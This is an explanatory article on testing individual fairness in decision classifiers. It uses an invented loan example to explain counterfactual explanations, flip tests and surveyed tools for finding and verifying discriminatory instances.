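# Contrastive and counterfactual explanations as tests of individual fairness

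## What does it mean to test a single decision for fairness?

Banks, employers, universities and courts use computer models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, a place or bail. Most checks on the fairness of these models compare groups, for example by measuring whether a model approves women as often as men. Other checks examine a single decision about one person, either by asking whether it would have been different had the applicant been of another sex or race, or by comparing it with the decision for a similar applicant from another group. Counterfactual or contrastive explanations, such as "you would have got the loan if your income had been higher", can help with these checks. Computer scientists developed such explanations to make opaque models easier to understand, and have since used them to study discrimination.

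The models are classifiers, programs that sort cases into classes such as "approve" and "reject". A typical classifier computes a score from the facts it has about a person and compares the score with a threshold. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, write the condition for a yes as f(x, s) ≥ τ, where f(x, s) is the score and τ is the threshold. The person's ordinary features are x, and s is the sensitive attribute, a characteristic such as sex, race or age on which the decision should not depend.

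In a learned model, a training program adjusts f until its outputs fit a record of past cases, so f can pick up the habits of the people who decided those cases. *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) describes how St George's Hospital Medical School built a screening program from its earlier human decisions. The human screeners had rejected applications with spelling and grammar mistakes, which non-native speakers made more often. The program came to link race, birthplace and address with rejection, and the link persisted after the applicants' English had improved.

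An address is an example of a proxy, a feature that carries information about a sensitive attribute. Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues (2024) give other examples in *On Explaining Unfairness*: personality tests can be proxies for disability, and keywords in a CV can be proxies for gender. Makhlouf and colleagues report that loan systems commonly use credit history, employment status, income, marital status, gender, age, address and housing status, so a lender may hold both sensitive attributes and their proxies.

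### A loan example

Consider a small invented lender. Each applicant has an income x (in thousands), a postcode z, which is 0 or 1, and a group a, which is also 0 or 1. Group is the sensitive attribute. The lender has two candidate rules:

- Rule 1: approve if x − 4a is at least 30.
- Rule 2: approve if x − 4z is at least 30.

Rule 1 subtracts 4 from the income of everyone in group 1 before comparing it with the threshold. Rule 2 doesn't use the group and instead subtracts 4 from the income of everyone in postcode 1. But 90% of group 1 live in postcode 1, compared with 10% of group 0. If the groups are equally large, nine out of ten residents of postcode 1 belong to group 1, so postcode is a strong proxy for group.

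Dana has an income of 32, lives in postcode 1 and belongs to group 1. Both rules give her a score of 28 and reject her. Was that unfair to her?

### Equal rates can hide unequal treatment

The commonest way to look for unfairness is to leave Dana aside and count. Group fairness is the requirement that some statistic come out equal, or nearly so, across groups. In its simplest version, which goes by the name of demographic parity or statistical parity, the statistic is the approval rate:

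P(approved | group 0) = P(approved | group 1)

Other versions compare error rates. Equalised odds, for instance, requires the model to approve the same share of good payers in every group, and likewise for bad payers. An auditor needs only a table of decisions and group labels for such checks, plus later outcomes when comparing error rates.

Software can approve two groups at the same rate and still treat individuals in a way that almost anyone would call unfair. In *Fairness Testing*, Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017) imagine loan software that approves the 30% of "green" applicants who have the most savings and a random 30% of "purple" applicants. The approval rates match, but a purple applicant with large savings has a 30% chance of getting a loan that a green applicant with the same savings is certain to get. A purple applicant with no savings also has a 30% chance, which is better than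 the chance of a green applicant with no savings.

Comparing error rates would probably expose this lender, since a lottery identifies good payers less accurately than a ranking by savings does, if savings predict repayment. But this comparison can miss other unfair decisions. Galhotra and colleagues also describe software that gives different answers to two applications that differ only in race, then favors the other race in a second pair. The two injustices cancel out in the approval rates, and also in the error rates if all four applicants would have repaid.

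Parity can also hide unfair treatment. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) describe a firm that deliberately picks unqualified members of a minority, so that their later failure will seem to justify turning the minority away. They also mention a milder variant, in which firms that expect an audit of their interview lists invite enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the best ones. The same kind of harm can occur without malice. Suppose the most talented students in a minority community go into engineering and the less talented into finance, while in the majority the pattern is reversed. An employer who ignores group membership and looks for finance students everywhere will hire the less talented minority students, even though it hires from both groups at the same rate.

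### Individual fairness

Dwork and colleagues proposed to compare people instead of rates. Their principle is that a classifier should treat similar individuals similarly, and they turned it into an inequality. Let M be the classifier. For each person x it gives a probability distribution over outcomes, Mx, such as "approve with probability 0.55, reject with probability 0.45". Let d(x, y) be the distance between persons x and y, a number that is small when they are alike for the purpose at hand. Let D measure the distance between two distributions. The classifier is individually fair if, for every pair of people x and y,

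D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y).

The difference in treatment must not exceed the difference between the people, a requirement called a Lipschitz condition. One choice for D is the statistical distance, which for a yes-or-no decision is the gap between the two approval probabilities. If Dana's distance from another applicant is 0.1 and the lender approves Dana with probability 0.55, it must approve the other applicant with a probability between 0.45 and 0.65.

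A rule without randomness gives each person a probability of 0 or 1, so D between two people is either 0 or 1. Any two people less than 1 apart must then get the same answer. If applicants can be lined up so that each is less than 1 from the next, everyone in the line must get the same answer, however far apart its ends are. A hard cut-off breaks this requirement because it gives two near neighbours different answers. Dwork and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the probability of approval rise gradually along the line. Many later researchers apply the inequality to scores. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, give the now-standard form, in which the gap between two predictions is at most a constant c times the distance between the two people. Some versions check only pairs within a set distance of each other.

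Fairness in this sense is a constraint and does little to identify good decisions. A lender can satisfy the inequality by rejecting everybody or by approving each applicant with probability one half. Dwork and colleagues therefore have the lender state its losses for each decision and choose the mapping with the lowest expected loss among those that satisfy the inequality. They show that a linear program can find this mapping.

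The result of the test then depends on d, the similarity metric, which is hard to choose. Dwork and colleagues wanted the metric to be specific to the task, public and open to revision, and imagined that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it. According to Benítez-Peña and colleagues, practitioners still use individual fairness less than group measures because the metric is hard to specify.

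The choice of distance looks easy when Dana is compared with an imaginary applicant who has the same income and postcode but belongs to group 0. If group membership is irrelevant to lending, the distance between the two should be zero, and the inequality then requires identical treatment. Benítez-Peña and colleagues call the imaginary applicant Dana's "counterfactual counterpart" and treat this check as a special case of individual fairness. In the flip test, an auditor changes only the sensitive attribute of an input and checks whether the output changes.

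Zhao and Ng point out that when a comparison between two real people fails, the violated inequality identifies the pair but does not show which of the two received the odd decision. They propose comparing each person's prediction with a weighted average of the predictions for similar people, so that a large gap can be traced to one individual. However, differences in opposite directions can cancel inside the average, as they do in group rates. The score also depends on who else is in the data, so the same person with the same prediction can look well treated in one population and badly treated in another.

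Individual fairness does not guarantee equal rates between groups, either. Dwork and colleagues give an example in which a minority makes up 10% of the population. Their metric sorts people into two tight clusters that are far apart, roughly those with low and high credit scores. If a bank shows the low cluster a worse loan offer, it satisfies the inequality because it treats neighbours alike, but 90% of the minority and only 10% of the majority see the worse offer. To equalise the rates, the bank must either treat the two clusters almost the same, which defeats its purpose, or treat minority and majority members of the same cluster differently. Benítez-Peña and colleagues describe the same conflict with thresholds. A single threshold keeps decisions consistent between neighbours but can leave the groups with unequal approval rates. Equalising the rates with separate thresholds means treating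 neighbours from different groups differently.

So finding equal rates and finding that Dana was treated like her neighbours are separate results, and an auditor can infer little about one from the other. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe two applicants who are identical except for their group. Both get credit, but the model's explanations count debt more heavily against one and income more generously for the other. The model would pass any test that compares only outcomes, which is one reason to look at explanations as well as decisions.

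### "Why this and not that?"

When people ask why something happened, they nearly always mean "Why P rather than Q?", even if they leave Q unspoken. P is the fact, and Q is the alternative they have in mind, called the contrast case or foil. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), an extensive survey of philosophy and psychology, Tim Miller found this to be perhaps the most important fact about how people explain things to each other.

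What counts as a good answer depends on the foil. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) gives the example of a program that labels a picture as a crow. A full account of the label would mention beak, feathers, wings and feet. That list doesn't help someone who asks why the program chose "crow" instead of "magpie", because magpies have all those features too. A useful answer would mention the magpie's white colouring. Miller takes the underlying rule from the philosopher Peter Lipton, who holds that to explain why P rather than Q, one cites a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of the case where Q failed to happen. The explanation can omit the rest of the causal history, which may be very long.

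Dana could ask the lender why it rejected her rather than approving her, or why it rejected her but approved Ben. Miller treats these as different kinds of contrastive question, because Dana's approval is hypothetical and Ben's really happened. The difference carries over to discrimination claims. If Dana asks about her own approval, she needs to find a change in her file that would have produced it. Asking about Ben means finding a comparator, the real or constructed person with whom someone claiming discrimination compares herself.

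Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave the standard method for finding that change. Their model sentence tells an applicant that the bank refused a loan because the applicant's income was £30,000, and that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. The applicant learns what the decision depended on without learning anything about the workings of the model. As a minimisation, with x for the person's actual data and f for the model, the counterfactual explanation is

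x* = the x′ that minimises d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x).

A counterfactual explanation is the nearest input that gets a different output. The distance d, which individual fairness uses to determine who deserves similar treatment, is used here to determine which changes to the input count as small.

To carry out the search, Wachter and colleagues pick a target output y′ and solve

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

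The squared term penalizes missing the target, and the other term penalizes straying from the person's real data. The program solves for x′, raises the weight λ, and solves again until the output is close enough to y′. Because the search can get stuck in a local optimum, the program runs it from several random starting points, and the different end points can serve as alternative explanations.

For the distance d, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the absolute change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies across people (its median absolute deviation), then adding up the results. Minimizing a sum of absolute changes tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps explanations short. The choice of distance has a large effect on the results. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average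 and entrance exam score. Then, for each of five students, they searched for the nearest input that would produce an average prediction. With an unweighted squared distance, and race restricted to its two valid values, the search changed one student's grade average to −1.6 and another's to 8.4. With the weighted distance, the search left all five grade averages unchanged and changed the exam scores instead, along with race for two students.

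Nearness alone is therefore not enough for a good counterfactual. The same mathematics produces adversarial examples, which are images changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier give a wildly wrong label. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge the connection. Later work adds conditions, which *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) lists as validity (the output really changes), plausibility (the new values resemble those of real people), similarity and minimality (small changes to few features), and actionability (the person could make the change).

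The search for a counterfactual does not model how income, job and address affect one another. It raises income without changing the job, even if nobody in that job earns that much. Wachter and colleagues defend this simplification by arguing that accurate causal models are hard to build and even harder to explain to a layperson. They add that explanations can help people spot errors in their records, and a clerical error in one field need not change the others.

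Some writers distinguish contrastive from counterfactual explanations. *A Survey of Contrastive and Counterfactual Explanation Generation Methods* uses "contrastive" for explanations of why the output was not different and "counterfactual" for explanations of how it could be changed. For a yes-or-no decision, the two are nearly the same, because identifying what would have changed the answer also explains why the other answer wasn't given.

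### Three things called "the counterfactual"

*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) discusses Nora, whose mortgage application a lender has refused. Two sentences might explain the refusal: "If Nora's annual income had been $60,000, she would have received the loan" and "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied the loan". The sentences have the same grammar, but researchers evaluate them with different methods, which Kasirzadeh and Smart trace to two traditions. Counterfactual explanations descend from the work of the philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, who judged "if" sentences by looking at the possible worlds most like ours. Work on fairness has relied on the causal models of Judea Pearl and others. Software testers added a simpler procedure, and the literature now uses the word "counterfactual" for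 three different things.

In the method of Wachter and colleagues, the analyst chooses an outcome different from the original one, then searches for the nearest input that yields it. Any feature may change, and the sensitive attribute may or may not be among those that do.

A flipped input comes from the opposite procedure. The analyst chooses the change first, from a = 1 to a = 0 with all else held constant, and then observes the outcome. Galhotra and colleagues define software as fair if no two inputs that differ only in the sensitive attribute get different outputs. They call a failure "causal discrimination". The label is accurate within the program, where changing the input causes the output to change, but it doesn't cover how race or sex has shaped anyone's income or address.

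To work out what a person would have been like had their sensitive attribute been different, the analyst needs a causal model. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) holds constant only those things that do not causally depend on the attribute, and lets the rest change with it. In one of its examples, members of a certain race are more likely to drive red cars, but no more likely to have accidents. If only the race recorded in a driver's file is changed, the car stays red, whereas changing race in the causal model may change the car's colour too. Counterfactual fairness requires the prediction to stay the same when race and everything that depends on it change in this way. The two methods produce the same altered file only when nothing else in it depends on the attribute.

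Fragkathoulas and colleagues warn that counterfactual explanations are not directly related to counterfactual fairness, and *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026), a study of credit decisions, also distinguishes the two. Other papers confuse counterfactual fairness with the flip test. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) illustrates it with a loan decision that stays the same when race or gender changes "provided all other attributes remain constant". Kasirzadeh and Smart, who urge more care with counterfactuals, also write that Kusner and colleagues' definition assumes the person's other features stay the same. Counterfactual fairness is sometimes confused with group fairness too. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024), Silva, who co-wrote the original definition, rebuts a published claim that counterfactual fairness and demographic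 parity are equivalent. Silva constructs a predictor whose outputs have the same distribution in both groups but which can still fail counterfactual fairness, depending on facts about individuals that no table of outcomes contains.

For Dana, whose file reads (x = 32, z = 1, a = 1), the three objects look like this:

| Meaning of "counterfactual" | Dana's counterpart | What the analyst must supply |
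|---|---|---|
| Nearest input with another outcome | The closest (x′, z′, a′) that the rule approves | A distance between inputs |
| Flipped input | (32, 1, 0) | A way to run the rule on new inputs |
| Person in a causal model | a = 0, with whatever income and postcode the model gives her | A causal model |

"Had Dana belonged to group 0" therefore has at least two readings. In the flipped input, she still lives in postcode 1, where only 10% of group 0 live. In a causal model, she might live in postcode 0 and earn more or less than 32. We can't tell from the 90% and 10% figures whether her postcode would change, because they show that group and postcode are correlated, but not why.

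## How do programs find decisions that change when only the sensitive attribute is flipped?

Dana fails the flip test under Rule 1 because when an auditor changes her group from 1 to 0, her score rises from 28 to 32, which turns her rejection into an approval. An input whose output changes this way is called a discriminatory instance, and we say that it flips.

With a rule this simple, an auditor can find every discriminatory instance by algebra. The decision flips for anyone who earns at least 30 but less than 34. If incomes are whole numbers from 0 to 99, there are 100 × 2 × 2 = 400 possible applicants, and the decision flips for 16 of them (four incomes, two postcodes, two groups). The lender approves the eight in group 0 but would reject them if they belonged to group 1. Rule 2 has no discriminatory instances because it doesn't use the group, even though its postcode penalty falls mainly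 on group 1.

Learned models seldom allow such algebra. A neural network, for example, computes its score through layers of simple units called neurons, and its formula can have thousands of terms. Trying every input is usually infeasible too, since twenty features with ten values each have 10²⁰ combinations. For most possible inputs, changing only the sensitive attribute does not change the decision. When Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *NeuronFair*, tested random inputs on networks trained on standard research datasets, the decision changed for between 1.4% and 31% of them, depending on the dataset and the sensitive attribute.

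### Estimating how often decisions flip

Galhotra and colleagues wrote Themis, a program that estimates the share of inputs that flip. They call this share the causal discrimination score. Let S be the software, K the set of all valid inputs and A the sensitive attributes under test. Then

score(A) = (number of inputs k in K for which some k′ in K differs from k only in A and S(k′) ≠ S(k)) / (number of inputs in K).

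For Rule 1 the score is 16/400, or 4%.

Themis needs a copy of the software that it can run and a list of the valid values of each feature. It draws an input at random, then tries other values of the sensitive attribute until the output changes or the values run out. After a minimum number of draws, it starts to compute a margin of error,

error = z √(p(1 − p)/r),

where r is the number of inputs drawn so far, p is the share that flipped, and z depends on the confidence the user wants (about 2.58 for 99%). It stops when the error falls below the user's tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.05 and a true share near 10%, about 240 draws are enough, whether the space holds 400 inputs or 10¹⁵. The stopping rule has a weak spot, however. If no input has flipped yet, p is zero and so is the computed error, so Themis stops as soon as it reaches the minimum number of draws. It would probably miss a flip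 that affects one input in 10,000.

Themis can also look for combinations of attributes that affect decisions together. Adding an attribute to a set can never lower the set's score, because an input whose decision flips when only race changes still counts when sex may change too. Once a set's score exceeds the user's limit, Themis can skip every larger set that contains it. This reduced the number of tests by a factor of 148 on average, although a few very large reductions pull that average up (the geometric mean was 26).

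Galhotra and colleagues tested Themis on 20 models, which they built by applying eight learning methods to two datasets. The census income dataset describes about 45,000 people in the United States, and the models predict whether each earns more than $50,000. The German credit dataset labels 1,000 people as good or bad credit risks. Twelve of the models came from methods designed to reduce discrimination, but some of these often changed their predictions when only sex or race was changed. A decision tree trained on the census data to avoid discrimination by sex gave men and women the favourable prediction at rates only 0.52 percentage points apart, but changing sex flipped its prediction for 11.27% of inputs, and changing race flipped it for 38.40%. A different method, designed to avoid discrimination by race, almost eliminated flips on race (0.08%) but had flips on sex for 34.50% of inputs.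 Most of the models without fairness measures flipped on fewer than 1% of inputs for either attribute.

One ordinary model scored 98.1% when both country of origin and race could change. That score isn't comparable with one for sex, because an input counts as flipped if any alternative value changes the output. The census data include about 40 countries, so each input has many more chances to flip.

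### Searching near the flips already found

Random sampling gives a good estimate of the share of decisions that change when only the sensitive attribute is flipped, but it finds few examples. Developers often want many, because they can add them to the training data and retrain the model to behave more consistently. Most later programs therefore try to generate as many of these discriminatory instances as possible, and *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) defines the task the same way.

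*Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay, 2018) presents a two-stage search called Aequitas. Like Themis, it has "black-box" access, meaning that it submits inputs and reads outputs without seeing how the model works. In the global stage, it draws inputs at random. If the decision flips for 1% of all inputs, 1,000 draws will find at least one such input with a probability above 99.99%. In the local stage, it takes each discriminatory instance, raises or lowers one ordinary feature by 1, tests the result, and continues from there. The idea is that most models give similar outputs for similar inputs, so decisions for the neighbours of a discriminatory instance probably flip too. For example, starting from Dana's income of 32, the search tries 31 and 33, and the decisions for applicants with those incomes also flip.

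When lowering a feature produces a flip, the most elaborate version of Aequitas becomes more likely to lower that feature next time. It also becomes more likely to choose features whose changes have produced flips. Udeshi and colleagues tested it on six models that predict income from the census data, with sex as the sensitive attribute. On average, Aequitas found 9.6 times as many discriminatory instances as random testing. The yield varied greatly between models. For a standard support vector machine (a classifier that separates the classes with a boundary as far as possible from both), only 1.2% of about 100,000 generated inputs produced flips, compared with 0.2% of random ones.

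Symbolic execution, an older technique from software testing, chooses the next input more systematically. The path an ordinary program takes through its if-statements can be written as a list of conditions, such as "income below 30" and "savings above 5". Symbolic execution records this list, reverses one condition, and uses a solver to find an input that meets the new list, so each test takes a path that earlier tests did not.

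A neural network has no readable if-statements, so *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models* (Agarwal, Lohia and colleagues, 2018) uses the branches of a decision tree instead. It builds the tree with LIME, a method that explains a single prediction by querying the model on many small variations of the input and fitting a simple model, here the decision tree, to the outputs. The search needs only black-box access to the network and some training records as starting points.

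Each condition in the tree has a confidence value, which the program uses to choose its next input. If flipping the sensitive attribute does not change the decision for the current input, the program reverses a high-confidence condition, which should lead to a part of the input space where the model behaves differently. If the decision does change, the program reverses a low-confidence condition on a non-sensitive feature and keeps all the others, so that the next input stays close to the current one.

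Agarwal and colleagues tested logistic regression models on 12 combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute, with at most 1,000 generated inputs for each. On average, the decision flipped for 30.3% of their inputs, compared with 6.4% for Themis. For sex in the German credit data, it flipped for 598 of their 1,000 inputs and 166 of Themis's 999. Themis did better only on a fraud dataset, with three flips to none. The new method found 3,638 discriminatory instances, 3,575 of them by searching close to an earlier one, so the gain came almost entirely from an idea that Aequitas also uses. The comparison is also a little unfair to Themis, because if few inputs flip, a random sample with few flips is an accurate measurement.

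### Searching with gradients and neurons

Testers with "white-box" access can see a network's internal weights, so they can compute its gradient. For each feature, the gradient shows whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases, and how fast. Attackers already used gradients to find small changes that fool a classifier. In *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) use them to look for decisions that change when only the sensitive attribute does. The work extends their earlier paper, *White-Box Fairness Testing through Adversarial Sampling*, and they call the program ADF.

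ADF starts from a real record and makes a twin that differs only in the sensitive attribute. If the model gives both the same output, ADF computes the gradient for each. It then finds the ordinary features on which the two gradients point the same way and changes each by one step, making the same changes to both twins. These steps push the pair towards the model's decision boundary, and the search succeeds if one twin crosses before the other. ADF then collects more examples nearby. At this stage, it is more likely to change features that the gradients show hardly affect the output, so that the twins stay on opposite sides of the boundary.

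Zhang and colleagues work through an example that starts with a real person's census record, for which changing the sex does not change the decision. One gradient step alters five other features, including weekly working hours, which go from 40 to 41, and the code for native country, which goes from 100, meaning "missing", to 39, the highest valid code. In the new record, changing the sex does change the decision. ADF then lowers the hours back to 40, and changing the sex still changes the decision, so the program counts a second discriminatory instance.

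Across three datasets, ADF found on average about 25 times as many discriminatory instances as Aequitas did. When the sensitive attribute was age in a Portuguese bank's marketing data, ADF found 364,758 and Aequitas found 8,949. Zhang and colleagues also ran ADF and their own reconstruction of Agarwal and colleagues' search for 500 seconds each, and ADF found about 6.5 times as many. But the share of inputs whose decision flipped was nearly the same (42.8% for ADF and 41.5% for the reconstruction), so the advantage of using gradients over symbolic execution was mostly speed.

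White-box methods need a model's weights, which outside auditors can seldom get from a company. *MAFT* (2024) removes this requirement by estimating the gradient from a black-box model's outputs. A two-stage search can then proceed much as before.

NeuronFair needs even more access than ADF, because it reads the activity of individual neurons. Zheng and colleagues feed the network pairs of records that differ only in the sensitive attribute. For each neuron, they average the absolute difference between its two responses:

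difference of neuron k = average over pairs of |response to x − response to x′|.

They pick the layer that reacts most and label its most reactive neurons "biased". Silencing these neurons reduced discrimination in their tests, which suggests that the neurons help cause the flips. The search then changes the ordinary features in the direction that pushes the biased neurons' responses to the twins further apart. At intervals, they add a few randomly chosen neurons to the target so that the search doesn't keep finding the same kind of case.

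NeuronFair avoids a problem with ADF by starting from neurons in the middle of the network. ADF's gradient at the output can shrink almost to zero, which leaves its search without a direction. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison on the bank data, NeuronFair found 302,821 discriminatory instances for age and ADF found 167,361. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records, NeuronFair found slightly fewer than ADF for race, 11,232 against 12,335. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the sparse encoding of those records across 400 columns weakens the signal from the neurons.

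### Why these counts are not rates of harm

The table compares results for a single attribute, sex, on the census data.

| Search | Model | Inputs generated | Inputs that flipped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis, as run by Agarwal and colleagues | Logistic regression | 990 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Symbolic execution (Agarwal and colleagues) | Logistic regression | 1,000 | 462 | 46.2% |
| Aequitas (Udeshi and colleagues) | Support vector machine designed to be fair | 357,375 | about 251,300 | 70.3% |
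| ADF (Zhang and colleagues) | Neural network | 259,227 | 47,644 | 18.4% |
| NeuronFair (Zheng and colleagues) | Neural network | about 434,100 | 122,370 | 28.2% |

The number of discriminatory instances a program finds depends on how long it ran, how many starting points it had and how finely the data divide each feature. These results therefore don't show that the support vector machine mistreats 70% of women, or that a neural network has wronged 122,370 people. If Rule 1's lender recorded incomes to the nearest hundred instead of the nearest thousand, the number of instances would rise from 16 to 160 without any change in the rule. ADF found 47,644 instances in its developers' experiment but 33,365 in Zheng and colleagues' comparison, which used a similar network and the same data.

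The percentages don't measure how common flips are across all possible inputs either, because the programs deliberately search where flips are common. The table gives 70.3% for the support vector machine, but Udeshi and colleagues estimated that its decision flips for 3.86% of inputs drawn evenly from the whole input space. For Zheng and colleagues' network, the share was 2.88% instead of 28.2%.

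These lower figures still describe possible inputs and not applicants. The causal discrimination score gives every valid combination of features the same weight, including combinations that few or no real people have. To get a rate for applicants, each input must count in proportion to how often it occurs:

rate = sum over inputs k of P(k) × (1 if k flips, 0 otherwise),

where P(k) is the share of applicants with the features k. Galhotra and colleagues provide for this with what they call the apparent discrimination score, which Themis computes on a population that the user supplies. The difference can be large. Only 4% of possible inputs flip under Rule 1, but if 30% of the lender's applicants earn between 30 and 33, then 30% of its decisions would flip. If all its applicants earned more than 40, none would.

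Some applicants whose decisions flip benefit from the rule. If half of the applicants in that income band belong to group 1, then 15% of all applicants are denied a loan because of their group, and another 15% get a loan they would be denied if they were in the other group. A count of flips that ignores their direction adds the two together.

Generated instances therefore show only that the model can treat two inputs differently solely because of the sensitive attribute. One valid instance is enough to prove this, and finding more doesn't strengthen the proof. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) makes the related criticism that such methods usually report that discriminatory instances exist without testing whether the disparity between groups is statistically significant.

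A program can keep to real applicants by checking each decision as the model makes it. In *Prediction Sensitivity*, Maughan, Ngong and Near (2022) propose a monitor for models already in use. They train a second model to predict a person's group from the other features, then compute two gradients for each applicant, one showing which features most affect the decision and the other showing which most indicate the group. The monitor multiplies the absolute values of the two gradients feature by feature and adds up the products. A high total means the decision depends heavily on features that reveal the group, and the system can send the case to a person. The monitor needs white-box access, and Maughan and colleagues acknowledge that it can raise false alarms because it relies on correlations.

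### Proving that no flip exists

A search that finds no flips may still have missed many. If 1,000 random inputs produce none, an auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all inputs flip, but in a space of 10¹⁵ inputs, 0.3% is three trillion.

Verification aims for a proof instead. The verifier writes down the conditions that a discriminatory instance would have to meet, then gives them to a solver, a program that either finds values that satisfy all the conditions or proves that there are none. For Rule 1 and an applicant with income x, the conditions are

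x − 4 < 30 (reject in group 1) and x ≥ 30 (approve in group 0).

The solver would return a value such as 32. If the verifier adds the condition x ≥ 34, no value of x satisfies the whole list, because the first condition requires x to be below 34. This proves, without testing individual applicants, that the decision cannot flip for any applicant who earns 34 or more.

Neural networks are much harder. In a common design, each neuron outputs zero when its input is negative and passes the input on when it is positive. Each neuron therefore has two cases, and a network with 100 neurons can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations.

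*Fairify* (2022) makes the task smaller by dividing the input space into regions. Within a small region, the verifier can often show that some neurons always output zero and remove them without changing the network's output. It then gives the smaller network to the solver. If the solver doesn't finish within a set time, Fairify removes more neurons using rules of thumb, such as ones based on the size of their weights, and tries again. A proof about the network left after this second round of removal may not hold for the original. The result can also be partial, with some regions proved fair and others undecided.

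*Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) describes a program that runs the network on a specific input, records the conditions that determined the calculation's path, and uses a solver to find inputs that take other paths, including ones that differ only in the sensitive attribute. If the program explores every path without finding a decision that changes, it has proved that none exists. But the number of paths grows so quickly with the size of the network that exploring them all is often impractical.

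Starting with a network that a verifier can handle may be easier. Before training, *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) uses Fairify to prove that a network is fair over the entire input space. It then trains the network with a procedure intended to preserve that property, so the guarantee for the finished model depends on both the initial proof and the training procedure. Ordinary training gives no such guarantee, and in the same experiments, ordinarily trained networks treated 96.8% of test cases fairly on the census data but only 25.6% on a law school dataset.

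### Describing where flips occur

Developers with a list of 100,000 discriminatory instances still need to know what the instances have in common. *Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents Remi, a program that turns such lists into rules. Remi pairs each record with a counterpart from another group and labels the pair "fair" if the outcomes agree and "unfair" if they differ. It then trains a decision tree to predict the label. Each branch that ends in mostly unfair pairs becomes a rule, such as "age at most 20.5 and at most 3.5 prior offences".

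The main example for Remi is a small hiring program. It hires applicants whose college rank is 5 or better (lower is better), and also those whose rank minus years of experience is less than 5. The program does not use ethnicity, so a plain flip test would find nothing. But the simulation that creates the applicants adds 5 to the college rank of everyone in one ethnic group, and Remi makes the same adjustment when it changes an applicant's ethnicity. Its test is therefore closer to using a causal model than to a plain flip test.

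Out of 30,000 simulated applicants, 2,250 got a different decision after the change. Remi produced 97 rules that covered 98% of these cases. One rule covers 301 applicants with a college rank of about 15 to 17 and 12 to 15 years of experience whose rank would worsen to between 18 and 23. For instance, an applicant with rank 16 and 13 years of experience gets the job, but would not with rank 21.

The rules are accurate but clumsy. One can work out from the hiring program's code that an applicant who moves into the disadvantaged group loses the job roughly when their original rank number is between their years of experience and their years of experience plus 5. On a graph of rank against experience, this is a single slanting band. A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a fixed number, so it has to cover the band with many small rectangles. Each of the 97 rules is easy to read,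 but people would struggle to see the simple pattern behind them.

Akash and colleagues also use the rules as guardrails. If a new applicant matches a rule, the system passes the case to a person instead of deciding automatically. In the hiring example, this reduced discriminatory instances from 2,250 to 2, though whether those applicants get equal treatment then depends on the people who review their cases. For 20 neural networks trained on the census and bank data, guardrails reduced discriminatory decisions by 40% to 70%.

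All these methods take the trained model as given. In *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026) instead ask whether the model's prediction for one person would change if a few of the past outcomes in its training data had been different. Dana passes the flip test under the lender's Rule 2, but if that rule came from a model trained on old lending decisions, the postcode penalty may come from loan officers who wrongly turned down people like her.

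Programs rank the training records by two measures to decide which labels to change, because they can't try every combination. There are about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to change ten labels out of 10,000. The first measure uses linear regression, where a prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels and the weights show how much each label matters. The second is the share of the network's neurons that are in the same state, on or off, for both the training record and the person in question. The program reverses the label at the top of the combined ranking, retrains the network and checks the prediction, then does the same with the top two, and so on up to a limit. Kim and colleagues tested the method on more than 1,100 cases from seven datasets and found that changing a small number of labels was often enough to change the prediction.

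The method is a useful supplement because it can be restricted to people who pass the flip test and to labels of training records from the same group. But a prediction close to the threshold may change after almost any alteration to the training data. If reversing three old rejections gets Dana her loan, she has learned which past decisions her result depends on. She would still need evidence about how the loan officers made those decisions to show that they were unfair.

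## What can a counterfactual explanation show about unfairness?

Suppose Dana's lender uses Rule 1, which subtracts 4 from the income of everyone in group 1, and she asks why it turned her down. The lender could truthfully answer that she would have got the loan if she had earned 34 instead of 32, or that she would have got it if she had belonged to group 0. The answer about her group reveals discrimination, but the one about income sounds like ordinary financial advice.

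A flip test would always check whether changing Dana's group changes her outcome. A program that looks for counterfactual explanations reports the nearest input with a different outcome, so what Dana learns depends on how the program measures distance. Suppose a difference of 10 in income counts as a distance of 1, so that raising her income from 32 to 34 is a distance of 0.2. If a change of group counts as 1, the program reports the higher income, and Dana doesn't learn about the discrimination. She does learn about it if a change of group counts as only 0.1, because the program then reports that change instead.

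The same is true of everyone in group 1. Rule 1's penalty is 4, so any applicant can make up for it by earning 4 more, which is a distance of 0.4. If changing group adds a distance of more than 0.4, the nearest counterfactual never includes a change of group. The lender could then explain every rejection truthfully without revealing the penalty.

### Locking and unlocking the sensitive attribute

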